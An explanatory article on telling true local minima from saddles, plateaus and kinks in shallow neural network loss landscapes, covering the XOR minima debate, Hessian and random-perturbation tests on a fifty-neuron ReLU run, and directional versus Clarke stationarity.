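# Does gradient descent end at a true local minimum? Testing and proving it in shallow neural networks

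## Why can training stop improving?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights to make the network's outputs match a set of examples. In the standard method, gradient descent, a program measures the mismatch as a single number, the loss, and repeatedly makes the small change to the weights that lowers the loss fastest. When the loss stops falling, the weights may be at a local minimum, where no small change lowers the loss. Or the loss could still fall if the run went on for longer or the weights moved in the right direction. Telling these cases apart is hard even in shallow networks, which have a single layer of hidden neurons between input and output.

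A hidden neuron does very little. Neuron $i$ multiplies the input $x$, a list of numbers, entry by entry with its own input weight vector $w_i$, adds up the products, and applies a fixed function $\rho$ to the sum. The network's output adds up the neurons' results, each multiplied by an output weight $h_i$:

$$\hat y(x)=\sum_i h_i\,\rho(w_i\cdot x).$$

A network with several outputs has one such sum for each of them, and every neuron then has one output weight per output. The usual choice of $\rho$ today is the ReLU, $\rho(z)=\max(0,z)$, which lets positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Older work used the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-z})$, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. The squared loss on examples $(x_k,y_k)$ is

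$$L=\tfrac12\sum_k\big(\hat y(x_k)-y_k\big)^2.$$

The training examples stay fixed, so the loss $L$ depends only on the weights $\theta$, and we can picture it as the height of a landscape. Each step of gradient descent replaces $\theta$ with $\theta-\eta\nabla L(\theta)$, where the gradient $\nabla L$ lists the slope of the loss in each weight and the step size $\eta$ is a small positive number.

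In *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks*, Wu, Şimşek and Ged (2025) trained fifty ReLU neurons on five examples for 500,000 steps, starting from weights very close to zero. The loss curve has three plateaus, long stretches where the loss hardly changes. The first two ended in steep drops at about steps 42,000 and 152,000, so the run could easily have looked finished at step 100,000. The third lasted until the run stopped.

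### Minima, saddles and slow regions

A stationary point is a setting of the weights from which no direction lowers the loss to first order. For a smooth function, this means the gradient is zero. There are several kinds of stationary points, which simple functions can illustrate.

A local minimum is a point with a neighbourhood in which no other point has lower loss. The function $x^2$ has a strict local minimum at zero, meaning that every nearby point is higher. The function $(xy-1)^2$ is zero along the whole curve $xy=1$, so each point on the curve is a local minimum but not a strict one. Some textbooks require a minimum to be strict, but that definition would suit neural networks poorly. In *Classification of all Stationary Points on a Neural Network Error Surface*, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers (1994) studied a network with seven weights and found that its perfect solutions fill a three-dimensional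 region, so none of them is a strict minimum.

A local minimum is spurious if its loss is higher than the lowest the network can reach. The textbook chapter *Optimization and Deep Learning*, from Dive into Deep Learning, illustrates this with the function $x\cos(\pi x)$ between $-1$ and $2$. The function has a shallow dip to about $-0.18$ near $x=-0.27$ and a much deeper one to about $-1.05$ near $x=1.09$. If gradient descent starts near the shallow dip, it ends there.

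A saddle point is a stationary point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum. For example, $x^2-y^2$ has a saddle point at the origin, where it rises along $x$ and falls along $y$. In one variable, $x^3$ has a saddle point at zero, where it is flat but has higher values to the right and lower values to the left.

The last plateau of a run therefore has three possible explanations. The weights may be at a local minimum, they may be close to a saddle point and about to leave it, or they may be in a region with no stationary point nearby, where the loss still falls but so slowly that training looks finished.

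Training can stall near a saddle point. Suppose the loss is $x^2-y^2$ and gradient descent starts at $x=1$, $y=10^{-6}$ with step size 0.1. Each step multiplies $x$ by 0.8 and $y$ by 1.2. By step 16 the loss has dropped from 1 to below 0.001, and it stays within 0.001 of zero until step 56. It then falls quickly, passing $-1$ at step 76. Starting at $y=10^{-12}$ makes the plateau about 76 steps longer, and if $y$ starts at exactly 0, the plateau never ends.

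Gradient descent is slow where a function is nearly flat. For example, $\tanh x$ rises from $-1$ to $1$ and is almost flat at both ends, with a slope of only 0.0013 at $x=4$. Starting there, gradient descent with step size 0.1 needs about 3,700 steps to reach $x=0$. After half of those steps, the value has fallen only from 0.9993 to 0.9987, so almost all of the improvement comes near the end.

On a loss curve, both plateaus look like a minimum until the loss starts falling again. The size of the gradient does not distinguish a plateau from a minimum, because the gradient shrinks near a smooth minimum, near a saddle and in a slow region. No fixed threshold on the gradient works either, because multiplying the loss by a constant scales the gradient by the same factor without moving the minima. Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer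 Perceptrons*, warned that people easily mistake a plateau for a local minimum in practical problems. The shape of the loss around the point distinguishes these cases.

### The second-order test and where ReLU networks break it

For smooth functions calculus has a standard way to examine that shape. Near a stationary point $\theta$ the first-order term vanishes, and a small move $\delta$ changes the loss by

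$$L(\theta+\delta)-L(\theta)\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its eigenvalues measure how strongly the loss curves upward or downward along a set of perpendicular directions. If all of them are positive, every small move raises the loss, and the point is a strict local minimum. If even one is negative, the loss falls along its direction, and the point cannot be a minimum.

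If the Hessian at a critical point has a zero eigenvalue and no negative ones, it can't show whether the point is a local minimum. As functions of $x$ and $y$, $x^2$, $x^2+y^4$ and $x^2-y^4$ all have the same Hessian at the origin, with eigenvalues 2 and 0. But the origin is a non-strict minimum of $x^2$, a strict minimum of $x^2+y^4$ and a saddle of $x^2-y^4$. The difference comes from higher-order terms, which the Hessian does not include.

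The test can fail for ReLU networks in two ways. The first is that the loss has kinks. The ReLU has a corner at zero, so the loss may have no ordinary gradient wherever a neuron receives exactly zero input from some training example, that is, wherever $w_i$ is orthogonal to some $x_k$. These points take up zero volume in weight space, so weights drawn at random would land on one with probability zero, but gradient descent can still reach them. In the fifty-neuron run, Wu and colleagues watched the input weight vectors of a group of neurons turn until they were orthogonal to the example $(0.7,1)$, and stay there. The function $|x|$ shows how this can happen. Its slope is $-1$ on one side of zero and $+1$ on the other, so each step moves back towards the corner. The gradient does not become small near the corner, and the Hessian does not exist there, so the test needs a condition on the slope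 in each direction separately instead of a zero gradient.

The second trouble remains where the loss is perfectly smooth. For any positive number $\beta$, $\max(0,\beta z)=\beta\max(0,z)$, and therefore

$$\frac{h_i}{\beta}\,\rho(\beta w_i\cdot x)=h_i\,\rho(w_i\cdot x).$$

Multiplying a neuron's input weights $w_i$ by $\beta$ and dividing its output weights $h_i$ by $\beta$ leaves the network's function, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Because of this rescaling freedom, varying $\beta$ moves the weights along a curve of constant loss, which passes through the original point in the direction $(w_i,-h_i)$. If the original point is stationary, the gradient is zero all along the curve, so its rate of change along the curve is also zero. At the original point, that rate of change is the Hessian applied to $(w_i,-h_i)$, so each neuron whose weights are not all zero contributes at least one zero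 eigenvalue to the Hessian.

The Hessian therefore can never confirm that a ReLU network with any non-zero neuron is at a local minimum, even at a perfect solution, though a negative eigenvalue still rules one out. One can fix each neuron's scale and test the remaining directions, but some of these are usually flat too. For example, small changes to the weights of a dead neuron, one that is inactive on every training example, don't affect the training loss.

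The rescaling freedom is also not the main source of flatness in practice. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Arjevani (2026) found that trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers had many eigenvalues near zero and a few well away from it. The same pattern appeared in very small networks and in networks with far more training examples than weights. In one family of perfect solutions for a symmetric version of the problem with $k$ classes, only $2k-1$ eigenvalues stay clear of zero, however many weights there are. Computed eigenvalues also contain rounding error, so a tiny negative one may really be zero. The eigenvalues therefore usually don't settle whether training has reached a local minimum.

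### The XOR minima that were not there

Sigmoid networks have neither kinks nor this rescaling freedom. People still misjudged them, and the best-documented case concerns a network with nine weights.

XOR is the function of two binary inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The smallest strictly layered network that can learn it has two hidden sigmoid neurons and a sigmoid output. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularized gradient descent in multi-layer networks with their 1985 report *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*. They trained networks on XOR hundreds of times and twice reached what they called a local minimum, the same one both times. The network answered two of the four input patterns correctly and gave 0.5 for the other two. It was in this state after seeing each pattern 6,587 times, whereas a typical run with two hidden neurons and the same step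 size learned XOR after about 245. More training only made the weights larger. They added in a footnote that a step size of 0.5 or above got the network out.

Stronger claims followed. In *Approximation of Boolean Functions by Sigmoidal Networks*, Blum (1989) claimed to have proved that a continuum of local minima with non-zero error exists. In 1991, Lisboa and Perantonis worked out the stationary points of the XOR network and, with the help of simulations, claimed that some of them were local minima. They gave the weights of five examples.

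The corrections took most of the 1990s. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers argued in 1994 that one of the Lisboa–Perantonis points, where both output weights are zero, is a saddle. They also used a smaller XOR network with one hidden neuron to show how such mistakes come about. At one of its saddle points, they plotted the error against each weight in turn, and the curves together give the impression of a minimum. The error falls only if several weights change together. Similarly, the function $x^2+y^2-3xy$ rises from the origin along both axes but falls along the diagonal $x=y$. Blum's continuum also turned out to consist of saddles.

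*XOR has no local minima* (Hamey, 1998) then proved the general statement for the two-hidden-neuron network by studying the routes along which a training algorithm could leave a supposed minimum. *Learning XOR* (Bland, 1998) returned to the five printed examples. From the first, 10,000 more steps of gradient descent lowered the summed squared error from 0.52 to just above 0.5, and 100,000 steps got it no lower. Yet a search in small steps that never raised the error led from there to two different solutions. The other four points also had descending routes. Bland then ran gradient descent from 2,744 starting points spread over the weight space. About 85% of the runs failed to reach a solution, but none of the failures was at a local minimum. His search accepted steps that left the error unchanged and could in principle jump over a narrow ridge, so it provides strong numerical evidence but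 not a proof. The proofs are by Hamey and by Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers.

All those runs had stalled with an error just above 0.5. Two patterns answered with 0.5 contribute $0.5^2$ each, or 0.5 in total. The other two answers can get closer to 0 and 1, but a sigmoid reaches those values only with infinitely large weights. So the weights keep growing and the error falls slowly towards 0.5 without reaching it, which puts the "minimum" at infinity. According to Bland, the route to a real solution starts off almost level, nearly at right angles to the direction of steepest descent, so gradient descent does not take it.

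*The local minima of the error surface of the 2-2-1 XOR network* (Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers, 1999) shows that regions of local minima occur only where one or both hidden neurons are saturated, with outputs at the flat ends of the sigmoid, for at least two patterns. It also shows that a strictly decreasing path leads from every finite point to zero error. This explains why experiments run in higher precision find fewer "local minima". In double precision, a sigmoid with an input above about 37 rounds to exactly 1 and its slope to exactly 0, so the computed surface is flat where the mathematical function still slopes.

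Bland partly blamed loose language. Some writers used "local minimum" for any region that the training program did not leave within a set number of steps. He called this usage indefensible because it depends on the program's settings. The footnote about the step size of 0.5 is an example.

The result covers one network and one loss, and small changes to either bring local minima back. *A local minimum for the 2-3-1 XOR network* (Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers, 1999) reports a region of local minima with non-zero error when the network has a third hidden neuron. This contradicted an accepted theorem whose proof worked only under an unusual definition of "local minimum". Many practitioners also add a penalty on large weights to the loss, which stops the weights from growing to infinity. *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks* (Mehta, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) reports a search of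 XOR networks with such a penalty that found many minima and even more saddles, in numbers that grow rapidly with the size of the network.

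## What does a random perturbation test show at the end of a training run?

One way to check for a local minimum is to make many small random changes to the weights and see whether any of them lowers the loss. Wu and colleagues did this at the end of their fifty-neuron run, and all 5,000 changes raised the loss. To judge how much this proves, we need to know how the weights reached the last plateau and what changes that lower the loss the test could have missed.

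### How the run reached its last plateau

The network has two inputs, fifty ReLU neurons and one output, so it has 150 weights. The second input is always 1, so each neuron adds to the output a function of the first input $x$ that is zero on one side of a corner and a sloping line on the other. The five examples have $x=-1,-0.6,-0.1,0.3,0.7$ and targets $0.28,-0.1,0.03,0.23,-0.22$. Wu and colleagues drew the starting weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $5\times10^{-6}$, and used a step size of 0.001. With weights this small the output is almost zero, so the loss starts at half the sum of the squared targets, 0.0953.

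During the first plateau the weights change a great deal, although the loss does not. Let $e_k$ be the network's error on example $k$ (output minus target), and let $d_i$ be the sum of $e_kx_k$ over the examples on which neuron $i$ is active. When the steps are small, gradient descent closely follows the equations

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt}=-h_i\,d_i,\qquad \frac{dh_i}{dt}=-w_i\cdot d_i,$$

where $t$ is the number of steps times the step size. These equations have a conserved quantity. The rate of change of $\|w_i\|^2$ is $-2h_i\,(w_i\cdot d_i)$, and so is the rate of change of $h_i^2$. Their difference,

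$$\|w_i\|^2-h_i^2,$$

therefore stays the same throughout training. Wu and colleagues credit the proof to Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*. Real steps have a finite size $\eta$, and each of them changes the difference by an amount proportional to $\eta^2$, which is tiny here. The difference starts at around $10^{-11}$, so any neuron that grows to a noticeable size has input weights and an output weight of almost exactly equal magnitude.

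We can now separate a neuron's size from its direction. Write $s$ for the common magnitude of $w_i$ and $h_i$, $u$ for the direction of $w_i$, and $\sigma=\pm1$ for the sign of $h_i$. Then

$$\frac{du}{dt}=-\sigma\big(d_i-(u\cdot d_i)\,u\big),\qquad \frac{ds}{dt}=-\sigma\,(u\cdot d_i)\,s.$$

The size $s$ appears only in the second equation. A tiny neuron turns as fast as a large one, but it grows at a rate proportional to its size. A neuron that starts at size $10^{-6}$ therefore has time to finish turning before it visibly affects the output.

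While all the neurons are tiny, they also have no influence on each other. The output is close to zero, so every error is close to $-y_k$ whatever the individual neurons do. The analysis in *Compressive Sensing* (2026) uses this by replacing the network's outputs with zero, after which each neuron moves independently. The direction of a neuron with a positive output weight then climbs towards a peak of the fixed function

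$$G(u)=\sum_k y_k\max(0,u\cdot x_k),$$

and a neuron with a negative output weight moves towards a valley. There are only a few peaks and valleys, so the neurons gather in a few directions. Maennel and colleagues proved that the data alone fix these directions, however many neurons the network has. In their experiments with one-dimensional inputs, the neurons' corners slid together while the loss hardly moved, and the loss fell only afterwards.

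With the five examples, $G$ has its highest peak for neurons with a positive output weight at 2.521 radians, measured anticlockwise from the first axis. In the run, one group of neurons settled at about 2.53 radians. The group initially turns toward the peak, which is only 0.01 radians from a kink at 2.531 radians, the direction orthogonal to the example $(0.7,1)$. As the group grows, the errors change and push it onto the kink.

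Other work supports the same sequence in different settings. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that aligned neurons stay close to their directions while they grow to full size. Because growth is exponential, the waiting time depends only on the logarithm of the starting size. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) shows that, for one class of data, the length of the alignment phase grows with the logarithm of one over the initial scale. Making the starting weights a thousand times smaller therefore adds a fixed amount of time to the phase.

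*Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the whole course of training for a network of two neurons that learns to imitate another network of two neurons. Both neurons first turn towards the direction halfway between their two targets, grow there and approach a saddle. They then split, and each moves to its own target. The paper proves that if the angle between the targets is at most 90 degrees, every stationary point at which both neurons are non-zero is either a perfect solution or a saddle. A plateau with two non-zero neurons therefore cannot be a poor local minimum in that problem, but the guarantee does not extend to a network of fifty neurons trained on five examples.

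In the fifty-neuron run, the group at 2.53 radians grew at about step 42,000 and gave the network's function its first corner. Another group grew at about step 152,000 and added a second corner. After that, the only small neurons left were dead.

### The test and the size of its noise

Wu and colleagues perturbed each of the 150 trained weights by a random number drawn independently and uniformly between $-\zeta$ and $\zeta$, with $\zeta\approx1.28\times10^{-4}$, and recorded the change in the loss. They repeated this 5,000 times, starting from the trained weights each time. Their histogram of the changes has only positive values.

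The noise must be neither too large nor too small. Noise that is too large moves the weights across kinks or out of the valley, so the results no longer describe the immediate surroundings of the point. Wu and colleagues therefore wanted $\zeta$ to be small enough that the straight line from the trained weights to the perturbed ones crosses no kink.

If the noise is too small, the sign of the change in loss becomes unreliable. One reason is that training never stops exactly at a stationary point, so some gradient $g$ remains. When the weights change by $\delta$, this gradient changes the loss by $g\cdot\delta$, which shrinks in proportion to the noise, while the effect of curvature shrinks with the square of the noise. Below a certain noise size the gradient therefore dominates, and about half of the random perturbations lower the loss even when the weights are very close to a true minimum.

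Rounding is the other reason. Computers often store numbers in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. Near a loss of 0.0953, neighbouring numbers are then about $7\times10^{-9}$ apart. Moving $10^{-5}$ along a direction of curvature 1 raises the loss by only $5\times10^{-11}$, which is too little for single precision to record. Double precision, with about sixteen digits, would record it.

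There is a way to separate the slope from the curvature. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, tested points by moving the weights by the same amount in opposite directions, $+\alpha v$ and $-\alpha v$. If $\Delta^+$ and $\Delta^-$ are the two changes in a function with gradient $g$ and Hessian $H$, then near the point

$$\Delta^+-\Delta^-\approx2\alpha\,g\cdot v,\qquad \Delta^++\Delta^-\approx\alpha^2\,v^\top Hv.$$

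The test can compare the change in loss from adding small random noise to the weights with the change from subtracting the same noise. The difference between the two changes depends only on the slope, and their sum only on the curvature. Researchers have used this on models with hundreds of weights and warned that random directions would probably miss some important ones in larger models. For ReLU networks, it also helps to repeat the test with half the noise. A rise due to curvature falls to a quarter of its size, while a rise due to a kink falls only to half.

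### What 5,000 rises can prove

If more than about 0.06% of all such random changes lowered the loss, 5,000 rises in a row would have had a probability below 5%. So with 95% confidence, fewer than about 0.06% of these changes lower the loss. But the point could still be a saddle, because a saddle needs only one descending direction, and that direction may account for a far smaller share of the random changes.

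The average change is even less informative. Each random number has mean square $\zeta^2/3$, so at a smooth stationary point the average change in the loss is

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{3}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H=\frac{\zeta^2}{6}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H,$$

where $\mathrm{tr}\,H$, the trace, is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. A few large positive eigenvalues can easily outweigh a small negative one. The histogram then lies almost entirely to the right of zero, and its shape hardly changes if one of the flat directions becomes a descending one.

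We can calculate the chance that the test finds a descending direction in the simple case where the loss falls along one direction, rises along $m$ others with curvature of the same magnitude, and is flat along the rest. A random change then lowers the loss only if its squared component along the falling direction exceeds the sum of its squared components along the rising ones. The table gives this chance for Gaussian noise, which is equally likely to point in any direction. Uniform noise gives nearly the same numbers if each of these directions involves many weights.

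| Rising directions | Chance that one draw lowers the loss | Expected drops in 5,000 draws | Chance of at least one drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.6% | 378 | almost 100% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 51 | almost 100% |
| 20 | 0.023% | 1.2 | 69% |
| 40 | 0.000017% | 0.0008 | 0.08% |

With ten rising directions, 5,000 draws are plenty to detect the saddle. With forty, the test would almost certainly miss it, and even 5 million draws would give only a slightly better than even chance of finding it. Lucchi, Orvieto and Solomou (2021), in *On the Second-order Convergence Properties of Random Search Methods*, proved more generally that if all but one of $d$ directions rise equally, the chance that a random step lowers the loss by a set amount shrinks roughly like $2^{-d}$.

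By this measure the fifty-neuron run is an easy case, because it has only five examples. At the kind of stationary point that Wu and colleagues' theorem certifies as a local minimum, the Hessian of a network with one output has at most one positive eigenvalue per example. At second order, the loss therefore rises in at most five directions and is flat in the other 145 or more. A saddle in this network has one additional rising direction and one falling direction for each small neuron that is not dead. If the loss were smooth, 5,000 draws would probably be enough.

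Networks with more examples do not have this protection. Unequal curvature also makes the test more likely to miss a falling direction. *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions* (Böttcher and Wheeler, 2022) examined a trained ResNet-56, an image classifier with 855,770 weights. The largest eigenvalue of its Hessian was 5007.9 and the smallest was $-16.4$, so the weights were near a saddle. Yet in plots of the loss along random directions, the point looked like a minimum. With one falling direction of curvature $-16.4$ and two rising directions of curvature 5007.9, only about 0.16% of random draws would lower the loss.

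Böttcher and Wheeler plotted the loss of a second classifier, DenseNet-121, along random directions, and it also appeared to be at a minimum. But its Hessian's smallest eigenvalue was $-109.1$, and moving along the corresponding direction reduced the training loss to less than a tenth of its value. They explain that a random slice shows, on average, only the mean curvature of the full landscape. *Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) found that Gaussian noise commonly raises the loss of trained deep networks on both sides of the point. A histogram showing only loss increases is therefore the usual result for a trained network, whether or not it has reached a minimum.

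### A kink can hide a saddle

The second plateau of the fifty-neuron run shows a more serious weakness in the perturbation test. We know the plateau was not a minimum, because gradient descent later left it. Wu and colleagues did not run the test there, but we can calculate from the five examples whether it would have detected this.

On the second plateau, only the group of neurons at 2.53 radians has grown. Its direction is orthogonal to $(0.7,1)$, and the lowest loss it can reach in that direction is 0.0755. From there, turning one of its neurons raises the loss with a slope of about $0.17h$ clockwise and about $0.10h$ anticlockwise, where $h$ is the neuron's output weight. The loss therefore has a V-shaped corner for each neuron in the group, and any change of direction raises the loss in proportion to the size of the change.

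The loss falls much more slowly on the way down from this saddle. A small neuron lowers the loss only if its input and output weights both change, and the decrease is proportional to the product of the two changes. Suppose the grown group has twenty neurons and there are twenty small neurons with weights close to zero. With noise of $1.28\times10^{-4}$, the corners raise the loss by about $1.2\times10^{-5}$ on average. The small neurons would lower it by less than $10^{-7}$, even if the noise moved every one of them in the best possible way. Almost every draw would therefore raise the loss, and the test would wrongly suggest that the second plateau is a minimum.

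The same problem affects the third plateau. In an earlier version of their paper, Wu and colleagues noted that all the stationary points of the run lie on kinks because of the first group's position. Rises in the loss from those kinks can therefore hide any second-order descent there. The 5,000 rises show that the loss does not slope downwards from the kinks in the directions sampled, but they are weak evidence about anything else.

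### Dead neurons can wake up

The noise is also large enough to cross the kinks that Wu and colleagues wanted to avoid. A neuron whose input weights point anywhere between 3.93 and 5.67 radians is inactive on all five examples. This range covers about 28% of all directions, so we expect about fourteen of the fifty neurons to start dead. They receive no gradient and keep their starting weights, which are of the order of $5\times10^{-6}$. The noise is about 25 times larger, so it gives these neurons practically random new directions and moves most of them across a kink, making them active.

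This matters because a small neuron that wakes up can lower the loss. The network still makes errors on the last plateau, and as long as it does, the function

$$F(u)=\sum_k e_k\max(0,u\cdot x_k)$$

cannot be zero everywhere, since it has a corner wherever $u$ is orthogonal to an example with a non-zero error. Choose a direction $u$ where $F(u)$ is not zero. Now give a dead neuron the input weights $tu$ for some tiny number $t$, and an output weight of the same size with the opposite sign to $F(u)$. The loss falls by about $t^2|F(u)|$.

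To make this change, the dead neuron's weights only have to shrink to nearly zero and then grow very slightly in a new direction. The total distance is barely more than their original size, about $10^{-5}$, so there are points with lower loss within about $10^{-5}$ of the final weights. Each of the 5,000 random draws in the test moved the weights much farther, by about $9\times10^{-4}$ in total, and none landed on a point with lower loss.

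The final weights can still be at a local minimum, because the neighbourhood without lower points may be very small. Here the dead neurons limit its radius to about $10^{-5}$, so a perturbation test needs smaller noise to stay inside it. But noise that small doesn't suit the grown neurons, so no single noise size works for both. On the second plateau, for example, each step of gradient descent moves the grown neurons' input weights by about $10^{-5}$, back and forth across the kink. A test with much smaller noise would mainly show which side of the kink each neuron happened to stop on.

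### Controls and stronger tests

The problems above suggest several controls, described below. Wu and colleagues reported none of them. They reported the perturbation test only at the end of training, for this run and for a run with two outputs.

If a random perturbation test can't recognise a saddle that gradient descent later left, it means little that the test finds no way to lower the loss on the last plateau. The easiest saddle to test is the point where all weights are zero. Close to it, each neuron's contribution changes sign when its output weight does, so about half of all random perturbations should lower the loss. The loss would typically change by about $10^{-8}$, hardly more than the spacing of single-precision numbers there, so the test needs double precision. The second plateau would be a harder control, and by the calculation above the test would not recognise it as a saddle.

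Perturbing only the small neurons keeps the grown neurons at their corners, which removes the first-order rises that hide the descent. On the second plateau, a large share of draws should then lower the loss. On the last plateau, the result depends on the size of the noise, because only dead neurons are small. Noise well below $5\times10^{-6}$ would leave most of them dead and the loss unchanged, while noise of $1.28\times10^{-4}$ would lower the loss in about half of the draws. The noise should therefore be proportional to each neuron's size.

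Continuing to train after the perturbation can reveal a descending direction that the perturbation alone misses. A random change that doesn't lower the loss may still have a small component along such a direction, and gradient descent amplifies that component exponentially, as in the example of $x^2-y^2$. Near a smooth saddle, the loss should eventually fall below the plateau, whereas near a minimum it should return to its old value, at the same point or a nearby one. The noise must again leave dead neurons dead. If it reactivates one and the loss then falls, lower loss can be reached from a point about $10^{-4}$ away, but the original point may still be a local minimum. Continuing from the unperturbed weights is no substitute, because dead neurons would never move.

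**Computing the lowest eigenvalue of the Hessian** is a direct way to look for the direction in which the loss curves down most strongly, instead of relying on a random perturbation to hit it. For a network with 150 weights, calculating the whole matrix and all its eigenvalues is almost instant. A small neuron that is not dead adds eigenvalues of approximately $\pm\|d_i\|$. On the first plateau, for neurons that are active on all five examples, the negative one is about $-0.38$, much too far from zero to be a rounding error.

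Large networks have too many weights to store the full Hessian, but a program can calculate the Hessian's product with any given vector without storing the matrix. Böttcher and Wheeler used such products to find the eigenvalue of largest magnitude, then subtracted it from all the eigenvalues and repeated the search to find the eigenvalue at the opposite end of the spectrum. Lucchi and colleagues developed a related method that uses only values of the loss to estimate the Hessian's effect on a vector and steers towards the direction of most negative curvature. The number of loss evaluations needed to reach a point without strong negative curvature then grows in proportion to the number of weights instead of exponentially.

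These methods assume that the Hessian exists, but it does not exist at the kinks of the fifty-neuron run. One could hold the directions of the grown neurons fixed and calculate the eigenvalues for the remaining weights. One would then need to check the slopes on both sides of each kink separately, because the loss may rise on one side and fall on the other.

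## What counts as a stationary point when the loss has kinks?

At a kink the loss may have no gradient, so a zero gradient cannot define a stationary point there. Kinks fill no volume in weight space, but Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Efficiently Testing Local Optimality and Escaping Saddles for ReLU Networks*, argue that this is no reason to ignore them, because critical points are exceptional in the same way. They cite a result by Laurent and Brecht that, with the hinge loss (a classification loss with straight pieces), all local minima of a shallow ReLU network lie on kinks, except in regions where the loss is constant. With the squared loss, minima can also lie elsewhere, but training still often moves neurons onto kinks.

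### How a kink attracts neurons

In a network with two inputs and one output, neuron $i$ switches between inactive and active on example $x_k$ when it turns past the direction perpendicular to $x_k$. At that point, the slope of the loss with respect to the neuron's angle jumps by $h_ie_k\|w_i\|\|x_k\|$, where $e_k$ is the error on that example. If the slope has the same sign on both sides, gradient descent carries the neuron past the kink. If the loss rises away from the kink on both sides, the kink attracts neurons, and if it falls on both sides, the kink repels them.

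Sahs, Pyle and colleagues (2020), in *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines*, found the same three cases by plotting the loss against the position of one corner in the network's function. Around an example, the curve is two parabolas that meet there, and the positions of their lowest points determine which case applies. Williams, Trager and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, give the rule of thumb that corners gather at examples whose error is large and opposite in sign to a weighted average of the neighbouring errors.

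The fifty-neuron run fits this rule. On the second plateau, the output is 0.22 too high at the fifth example and 0.20 too low at the fourth. Turning a grown neuron to make it active on the fifth example would raise an output that is already too high, and turning it the other way would worsen the fit to the first four. The group therefore stays at right angles to the fifth example.

How strongly kinks matter depends on the starting weights. Williams and colleagues showed that the corners hardly move if the input weights start out much larger than the output weights. With relatively larger output weights, the corners clustered at the examples. Neurons at a kink may later leave it, because the errors change as other neurons grow. Sahs and colleagues saw clusters stay at an example for some time, then suddenly move away together or split in two.

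### One-sided slopes

Although a kink may have no gradient, the loss still has a slope in each single direction. The one-sided directional derivative of $L$ at $\theta$ in the direction $v$ is

$$L'(\theta;v)=\lim_{t\downarrow0}\frac{L(\theta+tv)-L(\theta)}{t},$$

where $t$ approaches zero through positive values only. For $|x|$ at zero, it equals 1 in both directions. In a shallow ReLU network this limit always exists. A short enough move in a fixed direction takes no neuron across a kink, so the loss along the move is an ordinary polynomial in $t$.

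Wu and colleagues define a stationary point as one that is directionally stationary, meaning that $L'(\theta;v)\ge0$ for every direction $v$. Where the loss has a gradient, slopes in opposite directions are negatives of each other, so this condition holds only if every slope is zero, which is the usual definition.

Every local minimum is directionally stationary, because a direction with negative slope would lead to lower points arbitrarily close by. The converse holds for piecewise-affine functions, as Ye (2026) notes in *Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses*. It also holds for the squared loss if the output weights stay fixed, because the network's output is then linear in the input weights on each piece and the squared error is convex there. In the full network, the input and output weights multiply each other, which makes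 saddles possible. Any descent from a directionally stationary point must therefore change both.

The definition leaves out local maxima with a kink, such as the top of $-|x|$. This matters little for shallow ReLU networks. Wu and colleagues prove that such a network cannot be at a local maximum if any neuron is active on any example, because the loss curves upwards in that neuron's output weight.

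### Why Clarke stationarity is too generous

Much of the literature uses a weaker condition called Clarke stationarity, after the mathematician Frank Clarke. A point $\theta$ is Clarke stationary if zero is a limit of gradients at smooth points approaching $\theta$, or a weighted average of such limits.

Both $|x|$ and $-|x|$ have slopes $-1$ and $1$ next to zero. These average to zero, so zero is a Clarke stationary point of both functions. With step size 0.1 and a start at 0.05, gradient descent jumps back and forth between $0.05$ and $-0.05$ on $|x|$. On $-|x|$, it moves 0.1 further from zero at every step and reaches 1.05 after ten steps. Only $|x|$ is directionally stationary at zero.

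The same problem occurs with a single ReLU. Li, So and Ma (2020), in *Understanding Notions of Stationarity in Non-Smooth Optimization*, consider one neuron with one input weight $w$, an output weight fixed at 1, and one example with input 1 and target 1. The loss is

$$f(w)=\tfrac12\big(\max(0,w)-1\big)^2.$$

The gradient is 0 just left of $w=0$ and close to $-1$ just right of it. The point $w=0$ is therefore Clarke stationary, even though the loss falls as $w$ increases from zero, with initial slope $-1$, until the fit is perfect at $w=1$. Limiting stationarity is an intermediate notion that leaves out the averaging step. Under it, the top of $-|x|$ is not stationary, but $w=0$ still is, because the gradient on the left is exactly zero. Neither point is directionally stationary.

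Clarke stationarity remains useful because stochastic versions of gradient descent provably converge to Clarke stationary points. Such points can still have a downward slope, so Yun and colleagues check for negative slopes separately. The difference between Clarke and directional stationarity seems to matter in an experiment by Li and colleagues, who used 500 random starts to fit the maximum of several linear functions to noisy data. A method that follows gradients and ignores the kinks often ended at poor solutions. A slower method did better by converging to directionally stationary points, which are all local minima in this problem.

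### Why checking each weight separately is not enough

For a smooth function, the slopes along the coordinate axes determine the slope in every other direction. At a kink they do not. Wu and colleagues show this with the function

$$f(x,y,z)=|x-y|-|x+y|+z^2.$$

Along the $x$-axis and the $y$-axis the two absolute values cancel, and along the $z$-axis only $z^2$ remains, so all the slopes along the axes are zero at the origin. But in the direction $(1,1,0)$ the first term vanishes and the function falls as $-2t$. The origin would still count as stationary under the definition that Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek used for ReLU networks in 2022, which uses only the slopes along the axes.

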